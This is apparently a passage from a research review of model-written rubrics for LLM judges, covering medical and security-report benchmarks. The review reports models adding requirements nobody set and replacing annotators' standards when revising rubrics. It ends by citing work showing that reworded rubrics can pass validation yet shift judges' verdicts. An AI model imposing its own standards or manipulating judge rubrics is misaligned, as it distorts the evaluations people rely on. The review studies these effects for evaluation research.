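|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | – | 61.4 | – |
| Untrained author | 80.5 | 82.0 | 58.6 | 63.3 |
| Trained author | 81.2 | 83.5 | 62.7 | 64.5 |

Training the rubric writer improved the ordinary judge by 0.7 points for Qwen and 4.1 for Tulu, compared with 1.5 and 1.2 for the vetting judge, which was trained on the same rubrics. If the writer's training helped only the vetting judge, the ordinary judges should have gained little, but Tulu's gained more than its vetting judge did. The writer and judge always started from the same model, though, so the experiment can't rule out that the rubrics work only for judges from the writer's own model family.

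Training with several judges is one way to prevent a criteria writer from fitting too closely to one. EvoLM tests this with five small judges from four families and three versions of the reward. One version ignores the size of the score gap and rewards only how many judges favour the better answer and how much the judges agree. With criteria from a writer trained this way, OLMo's accuracy on JudgeBench was 47.4%, compared with 39.1% when the writer was trained with one judge and 38.0% when it was untrained. The other two versions lowered OLMo's accuracy on RewardBench 2 below its level with untrained criteria, although the paper says that all three versions do better with every judge. An older OLMo model was also among the five training judges, so even the successful version's result with OLMo does not show that it works with an unfamiliar family.

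## Do model-written criteria contain expert knowledge of the task?

Training can teach a model to write criteria that distinguish between two answers, but the criteria may still miss what a specialist would look for. In medicine or law, specialist knowledge is often the reason to use another model's criteria. Most of the evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, for which physicians wrote the criteria for a good reply to each conversation.

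In one of these conversations, a woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) prints the physicians' criteria next to those that Qwen3-14B wrote from the question alone. The two lists help a judge in different ways.

A criterion can state a *fact*. One of the physicians' criteria is that, if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby, the answer should tell the woman to raise her hips and not to push the cord back in. A judge that knows no obstetrics can check an answer against this criterion. A criterion can also be a *reminder* of what to check. One of Qwen's criteria is that the answer gives clear steps for arranging transport, so the judge must work out whether the steps are good. A criterion can also express a *taste*, a preference that makes the answer no more correct or useful, like the apology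 in the landlord's notice. When Asgari and colleagues had a model write checklists for reports on planted weaknesses, the model needed labelled examples to learn that advice on fixing the weaknesses was optional.

Criteria can give a judge knowledge it lacks only by stating facts. Criteria that serve as reminders can still help a judge that has the knowledge but would otherwise not check a particular point.

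### Matching the meanings

The most direct comparison looks for criteria that mean the same thing. Dhole has a small model rate the similarity of every pair of criteria from 0 to 9. *Precision* is the average, over the generated criteria, of each one's best rating against the physicians' list, divided by 9. *Recall* is the same average taken over the physicians' criteria. The two combine into

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

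Qwen3-14B scored 0.52 when it saw only the question. A vague criterion about urgency earns partial credit against every specific one about transfer, so this score doesn't mean that the model found half of the physicians' criteria. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, compared three definitions of a match on the same lists. F1 fell from around 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. The 26% to 54% recall that Zhang and colleagues found on RubricBench also depends on their matching rule.

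A model's criteria can also match human ones without any specialist knowledge. In Siro and colleagues' table, an average of 73% of the five models' distinct criteria for summaries of biomedical papers matched a human one when the models saw no sample outputs, compared with 61% for news summaries. The table therefore doesn't support their statement that overlap with human criteria was lowest for biomedical summaries. As described earlier, though, the models' scores for these summaries hardly agreed with people's.

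### Correlating the scores

Another approach compares the scores that the two lists produce, rather than their wording. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write several rubrics for each task and keep the one that best separated its own answers from those of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1 then added missing criteria and removed misleading ones. A judge used the finished rubric and the expert one separately to score answers from eight other models, some newer than GPT-5.1.

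The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.428 over four benchmarks of professional, consumer and medical tasks, and was 0.388 on HealthBench. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Selecting and refining the rubrics raised the average only moderately, from 0.359 for the first drafts. These figures are hard to judge without a second list of criteria for each question, written independently by another expert, because scores from two physicians' lists might not reach a correlation of 1 either.

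Scores from two lists of criteria can also correlate when the lists check entirely different things, because strong models tend to write answers that are better in many respects at once. In Skalnes and colleagues' data, GPT-5's answers met 67% of the physicians' criteria and Llama-4-Scout's met 45%, and many other sensible lists would also rank GPT-5 higher.

Comparing scores and comparing meaning can give different estimates of how much a method improves criteria. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, used two models and four methods to generate criteria for grading code written to reproduce a research paper's experiments. Giving the models additional help brought the scores much closer to those from the reference rubrics, with the best version approaching the human baseline, but the criteria became only modestly more similar in meaning to the reference rubrics.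 The generated criteria were often too fine-grained, produced scores that were too high and adapted poorly to the paper's field.

A correlation can't show that the scores are too high, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to rank attempts, but someone who uses the scores to decide whether an experiment has been reproduced successfully would accept too many failed attempts.

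Expert criteria are an imperfect reference too. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to criteria that a panel considered less essential. A language model played all five experts on the panel, so some of these reversals may be the model's mistakes. HealthBench has a more obvious problem. Tkachenko and colleagues found that its physician-written answers, which several studies treat as examples of good answers, do not score highly on the physicians' own criteria. When Skalnes and colleagues compared these answers with ones that a model had written to satisfy criteria for an unrelated question, the physicians' criteria favoured the physicians' answers only about 60% of the time.

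### Editing the answer

Skalnes and colleagues propose a third method, *interventional transfer*, which tests whether the same edits change an answer's score on two lists of criteria. A model edits an answer until it either passes or fails every criterion on one list, changing as little else as possible. A judge then checks how the edits affected the answer's score on the other list.

Let *P* be the number of criteria on the other list that the answer passes and *F* the number it fails. For an edit meant to improve the answer,

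*Q*⁺ = (*P*_after − *P*_before) / *F*_before,

which is the net share of failed criteria that the edit repaired. For an edit meant to make the answer worse,

*Q*⁻ = (*F*_after − *F*_before) / *P*_before,

which is the net share of passed criteria that the answer lost. A value of 1 means that the other list responded completely, and 0 means no net response. To get one figure for a set of questions, the method adds up the numerators and the denominators before dividing.

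In an invented example, a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever. A model writes five criteria for the reply. The original answer passes three because it recommends fluids, lists warning signs and mentions paracetamol. It fails the other two because it doesn't express sympathy or suggest a temperature diary. One edit adds the two missing elements, and another removes the three already there. The table shows how each edit changes the answer's results on six criteria written by a physician.

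| Physician's criterion | Original answer | Edited to pass the model's list | Edited to fail the model's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends fluids | pass | pass | fail |
| Lists signs that need urgent care | pass | pass | fail |
| Uses plain language | pass | pass | pass |
| Gives the paracetamol dose by weight | fail | fail | fail |
| Warns against aspirin | fail | fail | fail |
| Says to track how long the fever lasts | fail | pass | fail |
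| **Number passed** | **3** | **4** | **1** |

The improving edit gives *Q*⁺ = (4 − 3)/3 ≈ 0.33, because the diary also meets the physician's criterion about tracking the fever. The harmful edit gives *Q*⁻ = (5 − 3)/3 ≈ 0.67. The model's list would therefore work fairly well for detecting that an answer has become worse. An answer that satisfies the whole list still lacks the dose and the warning about aspirin, the two points on which the parent most needs a physician's knowledge.

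### The results on HealthBench

Skalnes and colleagues applied the method to 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of seven themes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra answered the questions and edited its own answers. Three models wrote criteria from the conversation alone: the small Qwen3.8-27B, the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Anthropic's Opus-5. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every answer three times against each list, and the majority verdict counted. All criteria had equal weight.

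| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other list |
|---|---|
| Fail every generated criterion | Lost 55–70% of the physicians' criteria it had passed |
| Fail every physicians' criterion | Lost 40–65% of the generated criteria it had passed |
| Pass every generated criterion | Gained 11% of the failed physicians' criteria with Opus-5's list, with no reliable gain for the other two |
| Pass every physicians' criterion | Reliable gain only on Qwen's list |

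The older methods did not reveal this asymmetry. On four published measures of similarity and correlation, all three models scored between 0.3 and 0.75, and most of the differences between them could have been due to chance. Interventional transfer did separate Opus-5 from Qwen, whose criteria produced no improvement on the physicians' list. Opus-5's lead of about 6 percentage points over DeepSeek could still be due to chance. The 11% gain is also small in absolute terms. The reported edit sizes imply that each answer initially failed about four of the physicians' criteria, so editing answers to pass Opus-5's whole list fixed fewer than one of these failures for every two answers.

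The likely reason for the asymmetry is that the criteria an answer already passes tend to cover obvious requirements, such as telling someone with chest pain to seek help. The physicians, the model writing the criteria and GPT-5.6-Terra all thought of these, so removing that advice lowers the score on both lists. The failed criteria concern points that GPT-5.6-Terra left out. Physicians' knowledge is most valuable where a strong model's answer falls short, but the lists have less in common there. Generated criteria that the answer passed had an average similarity of about 4.5 out of 9 to the closest physicians' criterion, compared with about 3.5 for those it failed.

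So if a new version of a health assistant scores lower on generated criteria, its developer has good reason to suspect that physicians would also find it worse, but a higher score is much weaker evidence of improvement.

However, the difference in edit size exaggerates the contrast. Making an answer fail all the generated criteria changed 339 words on average and cut it to 42% of its original length, while making it pass them all changed 78 words. An answer that loses more than half of its text will probably fail many of the physicians' criteria whichever passages are removed. The study has no control that deletes the same amount of text at random, so we can't tell how much of the loss is due to length alone. The harmful edits also had to change the result on more criteria, since the edit sizes imply that an answer initially passed about nine generated criteria and failed about three.

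Skalnes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by also editing answers for one criterion at a time. Editing an answer to pass a generated criterion it had failed improved it on at least one of the physicians' criteria in 13–18% of cases. Editing an answer to fail one it had passed made it worse on at least one of the physicians' criteria in 43–53% of cases. These harmful edits kept 92% of the answer's length but changed about twice as many words as the improving ones (63 against 29). The asymmetry is therefore probably real but smaller than the whole-list figures suggest.

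The result may not be general, because one model wrote and edited the answers. When the researchers repeated the test on answers from other models, most showed the same pattern, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 did not. Weaker models may also gain more from generated criteria, because their answers omit points that the criteria cover. Tkachenko and colleagues trained the small Qwen3.5-9B with their generated rubrics as the reward, and its score on the physicians' criteria for new questions rose by 20.5%. This does not necessarily contradict the small gains of GPT-5.6-Terra, because Qwen3.5-9B started from a lower level, its training went far beyond a minimal edit, and the model that wrote its rubrics was given physicians' sample answers.

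Because the study relies on one judge, a misreading that affects both lists can make them seem to agree, as in the GenRubric test described earlier, while inconsistent verdicts would make them seem less related. Some criteria may also receive nearly the same verdict whatever the answer contains, so editing the answer would hardly change its score on them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a finding consistent with this, that verdicts are partly predictable from the rubric alone. Repeating the study with physicians as judges, even on a small sample, would show how much these problems matter.

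### Do past cases or medical sources help?

*Retrieval*, which means searching a collection of documents for relevant material and adding it to the prompt, can supply specialist knowledge that an author lacks. Dhole's method, RubricRAG, retrieves criteria that physicians wrote for similar questions. In this experiment, Qwen3-14B wrote the criteria, with 20 examples in its prompt. The last column of the table shows the rank correlation between scores from the generated criteria and scores from the physicians' criteria, on physician-written answers to 300 questions.

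| Material given to the author | Similarity (F1) | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Physicians' criteria for random questions | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| Physicians' criteria for similar questions | 0.567 | 0.545 |

Random examples account for more than half of the gain in similarity and a third of the gain in correlation. They can't contain much knowledge about the question at hand, so they must help mainly by showing what physicians' criteria look like.

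The childbirth example suggests one way they do this. In the list that Qwen wrote from the question alone, all five criteria with negative points describe good behaviour. For instance, an answer loses four points if it "does not downplay the urgency of complications". With such lists, the physicians' answers averaged −0.035, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own criteria. Random examples raised the average to 0.397, so they seem to have corrected many of these reversed signs, which makes the scores more sensible without adding medical knowledge.

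Retrieving criteria for similar questions made the childbirth list more practical, mostly by prompting the model to cover monitoring the mother and baby, preparing for transport and the limited resources of the health post. But the list still omitted the advice about the umbilical cord and the uterine massage that the physicians' criteria recommend for heavy bleeding after birth. It also repeated itself, rewarding advice to transfer the woman and separately penalising its absence.

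*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves medical information instead of past criteria. The system searches trusted medical websites, breaks the results into single facts and separately works out what the user needs. It then writes criteria and checks them against those facts and needs. On 254 HealthBench conversations, its criteria covered 50.2% of the physicians' requirements, compared with about 41% for criteria that GPT-4o wrote in one step. On a Chinese medical benchmark, the figures were 31.9% and about 29%.

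This comparison changes the model and the whole procedure as well as the medical sources. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the part that works out the user's needs contributed most consistently to coverage. Much of what physicians look for apparently concerns the person asking, which medical websites can't supply. The medical facts may matter more for catching errors. In another test, again of whether criteria detect deterioration, GPT-4.1 introduced one clinical mistake into a good answer, such as a missing warning or the wrong degree of urgency. The intact answer won more often under the system's criteria than under GPT-4o's, by 7.8 percentage points.

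### From general tasks to medicine

Similar questions don't always need similar criteria. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a hotel room for two nights for at most $300 in total, including taxes and fees. A past hotel request with a limit of $300 per night would lead to the wrong criterion. A restaurant booking with a mandatory service charge is more useful, because its total also has to include every charge.

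Their method, RubricDuo, therefore labels each past criterion with the general requirement behind it, such as "budget compliance". The model writing the criteria first drafts a list using similar past questions and the relevant requirements. It then revises each criterion after reading past criteria with the same label, which may be from unrelated subjects.

Deng and colleagues used the method on HealthBench questions in two experiments, one with past cases from HealthBench and one with past cases from RubricBench, which covers general tasks. The table shows how much the model-written criteria overlapped with the physicians' criteria (F1 in per cent, counting only matches) and how often the answer assumed to be better got the higher score.

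| Method | Overlap, medical cases | Overlap, general cases | Better answer wins, medical cases | Better answer wins, general cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 18.8 | 19.0 | 40.0 | 41.4 |
| RubricRAG | 25.5 | 17.8 | 47.6 | 44.8 |
| RubricDuo | 25.6 | 20.4 | 52.0 | 47.9 |

Medical cases raised the overlap with physicians' criteria by almost seven points, but general cases hardly changed it. Even RubricDuo recovered only 17% of the physicians' criteria from general cases. Evidently, a model doesn't learn from other tasks what a physician would look for.

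Yet with general cases, RubricDuo chose the better answer 6.5 points more often than criteria written from the question alone, which is more than half of the 12 points it gained with medical cases. So criteria can become more useful for judging without getting much closer to the physicians' list, perhaps because general cases supply reminders that apply in any field. But this measure of judging is weak, because it counts the physician-written answers as better, and even the physicians' own criteria ranked those answers higher only 56.1% of the time.

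On RubricBench, where people had chosen the better answer, past cases helped less when a better model wrote the criteria. RubricDuo raised the judge's accuracy from 47.1% to 53.3% with criteria from Qwen3.7-flash, but only from 54.9% to 55.9% with criteria from the newer Qwen3.8-flash, a gain within the variation between runs. With human-written criteria, the judge reached 75.1%. The newer model seems to produce most of the reminders without past cases, and past cases don't supply whatever else the human criteria contain.

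### Telling facts, reminders and tastes apart

Experiments can separate facts from reminders fairly well by removing the specific information from a criterion. "Gives the correct dose for the child's weight" is a reminder, and adding the dose makes it a fact. If a judge does better with the dose than without it, the criterion has supplied knowledge. Lin's experiment with exam questions, described in the first section, did something similar. Agreement among the judges fell when the official answer was removed. None of the HealthBench studies in this report makes this comparison. Criteria written with a reference answer would contain more facts, but these would come from whoever wrote the answer.

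Editing answers to meet the criteria gives indirect evidence of whether the criteria contain expert knowledge. If a criterion states a drug's dose, a model can add it to an answer without already knowing it, but a criterion that only asks for the dose helps only if the model knows it. Passing all the generated criteria improved GPT-5.6-Terra's answers so little that the criteria can't have contained many facts that the physicians wanted and the answers lacked. They may well contain correct facts that the answers already included or the physicians didn't list.

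Reminders are much harder to separate from tastes. Matching and editing both count a generated criterion as irrelevant if it corresponds to nothing on the physicians' list, whether it is a useful point the physicians forgot or a habit of the model that wrote it. A criterion that does match may also be a taste, because physicians have tastes of their own. Human preferences provide some independent evidence. In Deng and colleagues' main experiment on RubricBench, criteria from a method called CaRG overlapped less with the human criteria than criteria written from the question alone did (35.5% against 39.1%), but they led to more accurate verdicts (50.9% against 47.1%). Some of the unmatched criteria must therefore have helped to predict what people preferred, though those preferences may also have been tastes.

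A better test would show physicians the original answer and a version edited to meet one model-written criterion that had no match in their own list, without telling them which is which. If they preferred the edited version for medical reasons, their list had missed something, but if they had no preference, the criterion probably reflected taste rather than medical knowledge.

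## Do criteria carry the standards of the model that wrote them?

A criterion that expresses only its author's taste matters little unless it changes the verdicts. Asgari and colleagues measured how much such a criterion can change them. They planted the flaws in their task themselves, so they knew the right verdict on every answer.

The answers are reports on security weaknesses in a company's cloud accounts. The researchers invented 12 companies, described each in an inventory and planted two weaknesses in each. At one company, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and the account that holds the folder keeps no log of who opens the files. The inventory also lists a folder of website files that is public by design, and minor points that a report may leave out, such as missing locks on the accounts. Each company has two correct reports and four flawed ones, which miss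 a weakness, invent one, place one on the wrong account or exaggerate its consequences.

The researchers wrote six yes/no criteria per company with the planted weaknesses in mind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 12 per company from the inventory alone. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, saw the inventory, the report and one of the two lists, and a report passed only if it met every criterion. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed.

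| How the judge received the criteria | Researchers' criteria | Opus's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Separate yes/no questions | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each scored from 1 to 5, with 4 needed to pass | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Both lists caught every flawed report. When Haiku or Opus replaced Sonnet as the judge, 95.8% to 100% of correct reports passed under the yes/no version of the researchers' list, and 0% to 4.2% passed under Opus's list. Changing the criteria moved the pass rate by more than 90 points, while changing the judge moved it by about four.

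The researchers knew which points were optional, so this is not quite a comparison between people and a model. Opus's instructions did not specify what a correct report has to contain, so it had to guess. A security specialist with the same instructions might also have guessed wrong, but the experiment did not test this. It does show that a wrong guess about the standard carries over almost entirely into the verdicts.

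### Requirements that nobody set

A correct report on the payroll company says that the payroll folder is public, that logging is off and that the public website files are expected. Opus's list also requires the report to recommend closing public access to the folder, mention the missing locks or gaps in the protection against deletion, and give a remedy for each finding. The task did not require any of this, though a client might well want it. The correct reports contain no such advice, so any one of these criteria is enough to fail them.

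The length of the list does not explain why Opus's criteria rejected so many correct reports. The researchers' first two criteria caught 52.1% of flawed reports, the first four caught 74.0%, and all six caught 100%, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. Opus had ranked its criteria by importance, and even its top four passed only 20.8% of correct reports.

Models also write needlessly strict criteria for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues had the criteria in RubricBench rated for rigidity and necessity. The two ratings correlated only weakly for model-written criteria (0.133) and more strongly for human-written ones. But a model's standard isn't always stricter than the intended one, since the criteria that Hong and colleagues studied produced scores that were too high.

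Without criteria, the judges in the security task were too lenient. All three passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that missed a weakness, Haiku passed 83.3% of them, and Opus passed 75.0%. The judges did not check for omissions until they had a criterion that required it, so good criteria greatly improved their verdicts.

### How small errors multiply

Under "all must pass", even criteria that are nearly right can add up to a bad rubric. Let *eₖ* be the share of correct answers that criterion *k* wrongly fails. If these errors are independent,

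share of correct answers that pass = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *eₙ*).

If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers, only about 60% of correct answers (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten. Someone who checked any one of these criteria on correct answers would see it work 19 times out of 20. For 90% of correct answers to pass the whole list, each criterion could wrongly fail only about 1%. Across 12 versions of the security rubrics, multiplying the individual pass rates this way predicted the actual pass rate to within two percentage points.

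Accuracy can hide the problem. For their later experiments, Asgari and colleagues enlarged the test set to 36 correct and 72 flawed reports. They also added a third weakness to each inventory without showing it to the models that wrote or revised the criteria. Twelve of the flawed reports, called *unplanned omissions*, had been correct before this addition but now omitted a real weakness.

On this set, a shorter checklist drafted by Opus passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. This is the checklist from the first section, which is 89% accurate (0.10 × 5.6% + 0.90 × 98.6%) when 90% of the reports are flawed.

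The researchers' own criteria passed 97.2% of correct reports but caught only 83.3% of flawed ones, because they missed all the unplanned omissions. On the same mix, where 90% of reports are flawed, their accuracy would be about 85%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose Opus's nearly useless draft. Rejecting every report unread would beat both, at 90%. On a set with equal numbers of correct and flawed reports, the researchers' criteria would score 90% and Opus's draft 52%.

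Allowing one "no" raised the pass rate of Opus's draft to 69.4%, but a looser rule can also let flawed reports pass. The enlarged set has six flawed reports on the payroll company. Four of them fail the researchers' criteria by a single "no", so they would pass if one "no" were allowed.

### The same effect with human labels

Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on two public datasets with human labels. SummEdits contains summaries that people marked as consistent or inconsistent with a conversation, and RAGTruth contains answers and summaries in which people marked unsupported statements. Opus wrote ten general criteria for each dataset, in order of importance, and Sonnet judged with the first three, the first six or all ten. This time, the researchers gave Opus the standard that a claim is supported if the source states it or directly implies it.

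| Criteria | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| First 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| First 6 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| All 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Half the items in each dataset are good, so the average of the two rates is the judge's accuracy. In this direct test of borrowed criteria, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 83.6% with no criteria to 80.2% with all ten of Opus's on SummEdits, and from 84.4% to 68.1% on RAGTruth. The first three criteria alone did little or no harm on either dataset.

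One RAGTruth question is why the company Oracle has two chief executives. According to the source passages, the founder stepped down and named two successors. The annotators had accepted an answer that gives this as the reason, but it failed a criterion against inferences that go beyond the source. More than half of the 40 good answers to questions failed that criterion.

When Sonnet read the same ten criteria as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the good RAGTruth responses instead of 41.2%. The format made little difference in the security task, where the correct reports plainly lacked what Opus's criteria required. The format matters for borderline faults because a judge that gives an overall verdict can decide one is too small to count.

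### How much depends on the judge?

The judges in these experiments are all Claude models, and so is the model that wrote the criteria. Judges from different companies might disagree more, though Lin provides some evidence that they need not. Six judges (three configurations each of a GPT model and a Claude model) graded the same answers to 24 exam questions, using a fixed rubric for each question. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. But most of the questions came with an official answer, which accounted for nearly all of the judges' agreement, so the result may not hold for criteria that leave more to the judge.

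The Claude judges disagreed when the criteria were vague. Asgari and colleagues had them rate the security reports from 1 to 5 on three general qualities and required a 5 on each to pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The standard of the model that wrote the criteria outweighs the judge's own only if the criteria are specific enough to express it.

The judge must also be able to apply the criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, the small model Qwen2.5-7B checked answers from four models against the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. The predictor mentioned in the first section, which is given only the criterion and not the answer, forecast Qwen's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. Balanced accuracy is the average of the predictor's accuracy on "met" and on "not met" verdicts, and guessing would give 0.50.

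The predictor may only have learned which criteria are hard to meet. Criteria judged "not met" contained words such as "fail" and "not" more often, which fits this explanation. The researchers therefore also had a model write two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen's verdict changed in the right direction for only 37.7% of these pairs, and in the wrong direction for 17.8%. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, despite a manual check, but a judge that applied the criteria well should have done far better.

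In another test, the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. This is weaker evidence, because an answer that never mentions an ambulance fails both "recommends an ambulance" and "advises against an ambulance". The study suggests that with a weak judge, a criterion's wording can affect the verdict more than the answer's content. It doesn't show that model-written criteria are worse, because clinicians wrote the ones it tested.

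### Credit and blame for single criteria

Improving a rubric requires knowing which criteria catch bad answers and which fail good ones. Counting how often each criterion gets a "no" is misleading, because several criteria may fail the same answer. Asgari and colleagues instead divide responsibility among the criteria using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. Each criterion's share is the average difference it makes when the criteria are added in random order.

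Here the players are criteria joining a checklist. An answer's verdict turns from pass to fail when the first criterion with a "no" joins, and each of those criteria is equally likely to be first. If *Fᵢ* is the set of criteria with a "no" for answer *i*, and |*Fᵢ*| is their number, then

share of criterion *j* = 1/|*Fᵢ*| if *j* is in *Fᵢ*, and 0 otherwise.

A criterion's *credit* is the sum of its shares over the bad answers, and its *blame* is the sum over the good ones. It has a *unique catch* if at least one bad answer fails it and no other criterion. The table below adapts an example from the paper to the landlord's checklist, using five invented notices.

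| Notice | Landlord's verdict | Criteria with a "no" | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | day and hours | 1 |
| 2 | bad | day and hours; contact | 1/2 |
| 3 | bad | contact; length; apology | 1/3 |
| 4 | good | apology | 1 |
| 5 | good | none | – |

The day-and-hours criterion has a credit of 1.5 and a unique catch, so deleting it would let notice 1 pass. The contact criterion has a credit of 0.83 and the length criterion 0.33, but neither has a unique catch, and the landlord could delete either without changing a verdict. The apology criterion has a credit of 0.33 and a blame of 1. Deleting it would lose no catches and would let notice 4, which is good, pass. The credits add up to the three bad notices caught, and the blame adds up to the one good notice rejected.

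These values depend on which other criteria are on the list. If the landlord deleted both the contact and the length criteria, only the apology criterion would still catch notice 3, so the shares need recalculating after every change. A criterion may also get zero credit only because none of the labelled answers had the fault it checks for.

### When a model revises the criteria

Developers often ask a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues tested how such a review affects a good rubric, starting with two. One was their own list for the security task. The other was Opus's draft, which Opus had revised using 36 reports from four of the companies. Each report was labelled only "pass" or "fail", and Opus also saw where the judge had gone wrong.

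With the labels, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to over 80% (75% for the eight companies whose reports Opus had not seen), and the rubric still caught nearly every flawed report. Opus had inferred that advice was optional. It also added an open question about whether the report mentions every other weakness in the inventory, and this question caught all 12 unplanned omissions.

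Claude models then revised both rubrics for four rounds without labels. The table shows where each rubric lost most.

| Reviser | Researchers' rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unplanned omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 5.6% | 25.0% |
| Opus, second run | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, number of criteria fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |
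| Opus, may only delete or merge | 100% | 100% |

The researchers' rubric became too strict because the revisers added their own requirements. The original had one criterion that required advice on fixing a weakness, while Opus's final revisions had 13 across the 12 companies. For the payroll company, every correct report failed the same three final criteria.

The revisers removed or changed the label-taught rubric's open question about other weaknesses. Opus deleted it nearly everywhere, calling it "the vague completeness check" in one note. Sonnet turned it into a closed list of expected items, and Haiku wrote the answer into it for several companies. These edits were reasonable given what the revisers could see. Their inventories contained no further weakness, and nothing in their instructions indicated that the question came from labels. Telling them this might have been enough to save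 it, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Across all 12 series of revisions, the revisers deleted 186 criteria, of which 78 had a unique catch and only two carried any blame. Both figures make the revisers look worse than they were, because the starting rubrics had little blame to remove and some deletions were mergers that kept the catch. By the fourth round, the 12 series had lost a total of 43 catches, all through unplanned omissions.

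Letting the model write its own tests didn't help either. A model started again from the draft criteria that passed 5.6% of correct reports, wrote sample reports with intended verdicts, and revised the criteria wherever the judge disagreed with those verdicts. The judge agreed on at least 71 of the 72 samples in every round, but the pass rate for the real correct reports stayed at 5.6%. Advice was optional, but the model had included it in every sample report that was meant to pass, so the samples never tested whether the judge would pass a correct report without it.

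The results on human-labelled data are similar. The table shows the share of good answers that passed among items the researchers had not used for teaching.

| Stage | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Opus's draft | 72.5% | 42.9% |
| After teaching with human labels | 78.4% | 71.4% |
| After one free revision | 54.9% | 46.4% |
| After two free revisions | 58.8% | 48.2% |
| After two rounds of deleting or merging only | 70.6% | 69.6% |

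The first free revision undid almost all the benefit of the labels on RAGTruth and more than all of it on SummEdits. Opus had learned from the labels that RAGTruth's annotators forgave small slips in minor details. During its review, it removed this exemption, arguing that a misquoted number is unfaithful even in a minor detail. That standard is defensible, and some users would prefer it to the annotators'. The experiment shows that the model replaced the annotators' standard with its own, but it can't show which is right.

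### Revision without labels in other studies

Other ways of revising criteria without labels have been less harmful. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagreed most, with instructions not to add requirements. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost no effect. But the judges came no closer to human experts. Their correlation with the experts' ratings changed by −0.007, well within the range of chance. For medical answers and dialogue, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with experts clearly improved.

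So clearer wording can make judges agree on a reading of the criteria that people don't share. The human ratings did not diverge further, as they might have if Opus had been free to add requirements. But as with the scores for reproduced research, a correlation can't rule out that the judges became uniformly stricter.

Tkachenko and colleagues, whose method an earlier section described, report that revising the criteria improved them. One round of revision raised the average correlation with scores from expert rubrics from 0.364 to 0.408, and a second raised it to 0.428. The gains came from two steps. In the first, the model wrote answers designed to expose gaps in the list of criteria, and a separate call looked for faults in those answers without seeing the criteria. The second step removed criteria that an evasive answer could meet or that a weak model's answers met clearly more often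 than a strong model's. Comparing the list with the prompt and with unused drafts contributed nothing.

These steps use evidence from outside the list, which may be why they work better than a plain review. On two of the four benchmarks, the model could also consult an expert's answer or reasoning. The measure is also more lenient than the one in the security task. If stronger models tend to give advice, a criterion that requires advice may even improve the ranking of answers. Under "all must pass", the same criterion would reject every correct report that gives no advice.

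### Safeguards against drift

The simplest safeguard in Asgari and colleagues' experiments let a model delete or merge criteria but not add or tighten them. It did no damage in the security task, but on SummEdits it lowered the share of good summaries that passed by 8 points. The drop may be due to chance, or to some mergers that produced longer and more demanding criteria.

For free revisions, the researchers tested four rules that decide which changes to accept:

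- A *regression test* accepts a revision only if it causes almost no new errors on labelled examples.
- A *freeze* protects criteria that came from people or from labels, and blocks new criteria that fail more than half of all reports. It needs no further labels.
- A *credit rule* blocks the deletion of any criterion with a unique catch and the addition of any criterion with blame.
- A *combination* applies both the freeze and the credit rule.

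The regression test rejected every revision in nine of ten series. In the other series, it accepted a revision that changed no verdict on the labelled examples but lowered the share of correct reports that passed for the remaining companies from 95.8% to 70.8%. Similarly, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a reworded rubric can pass validation on one set of tasks and still shift a judge's verdicts on another, and that the shift can carry over to other judges.

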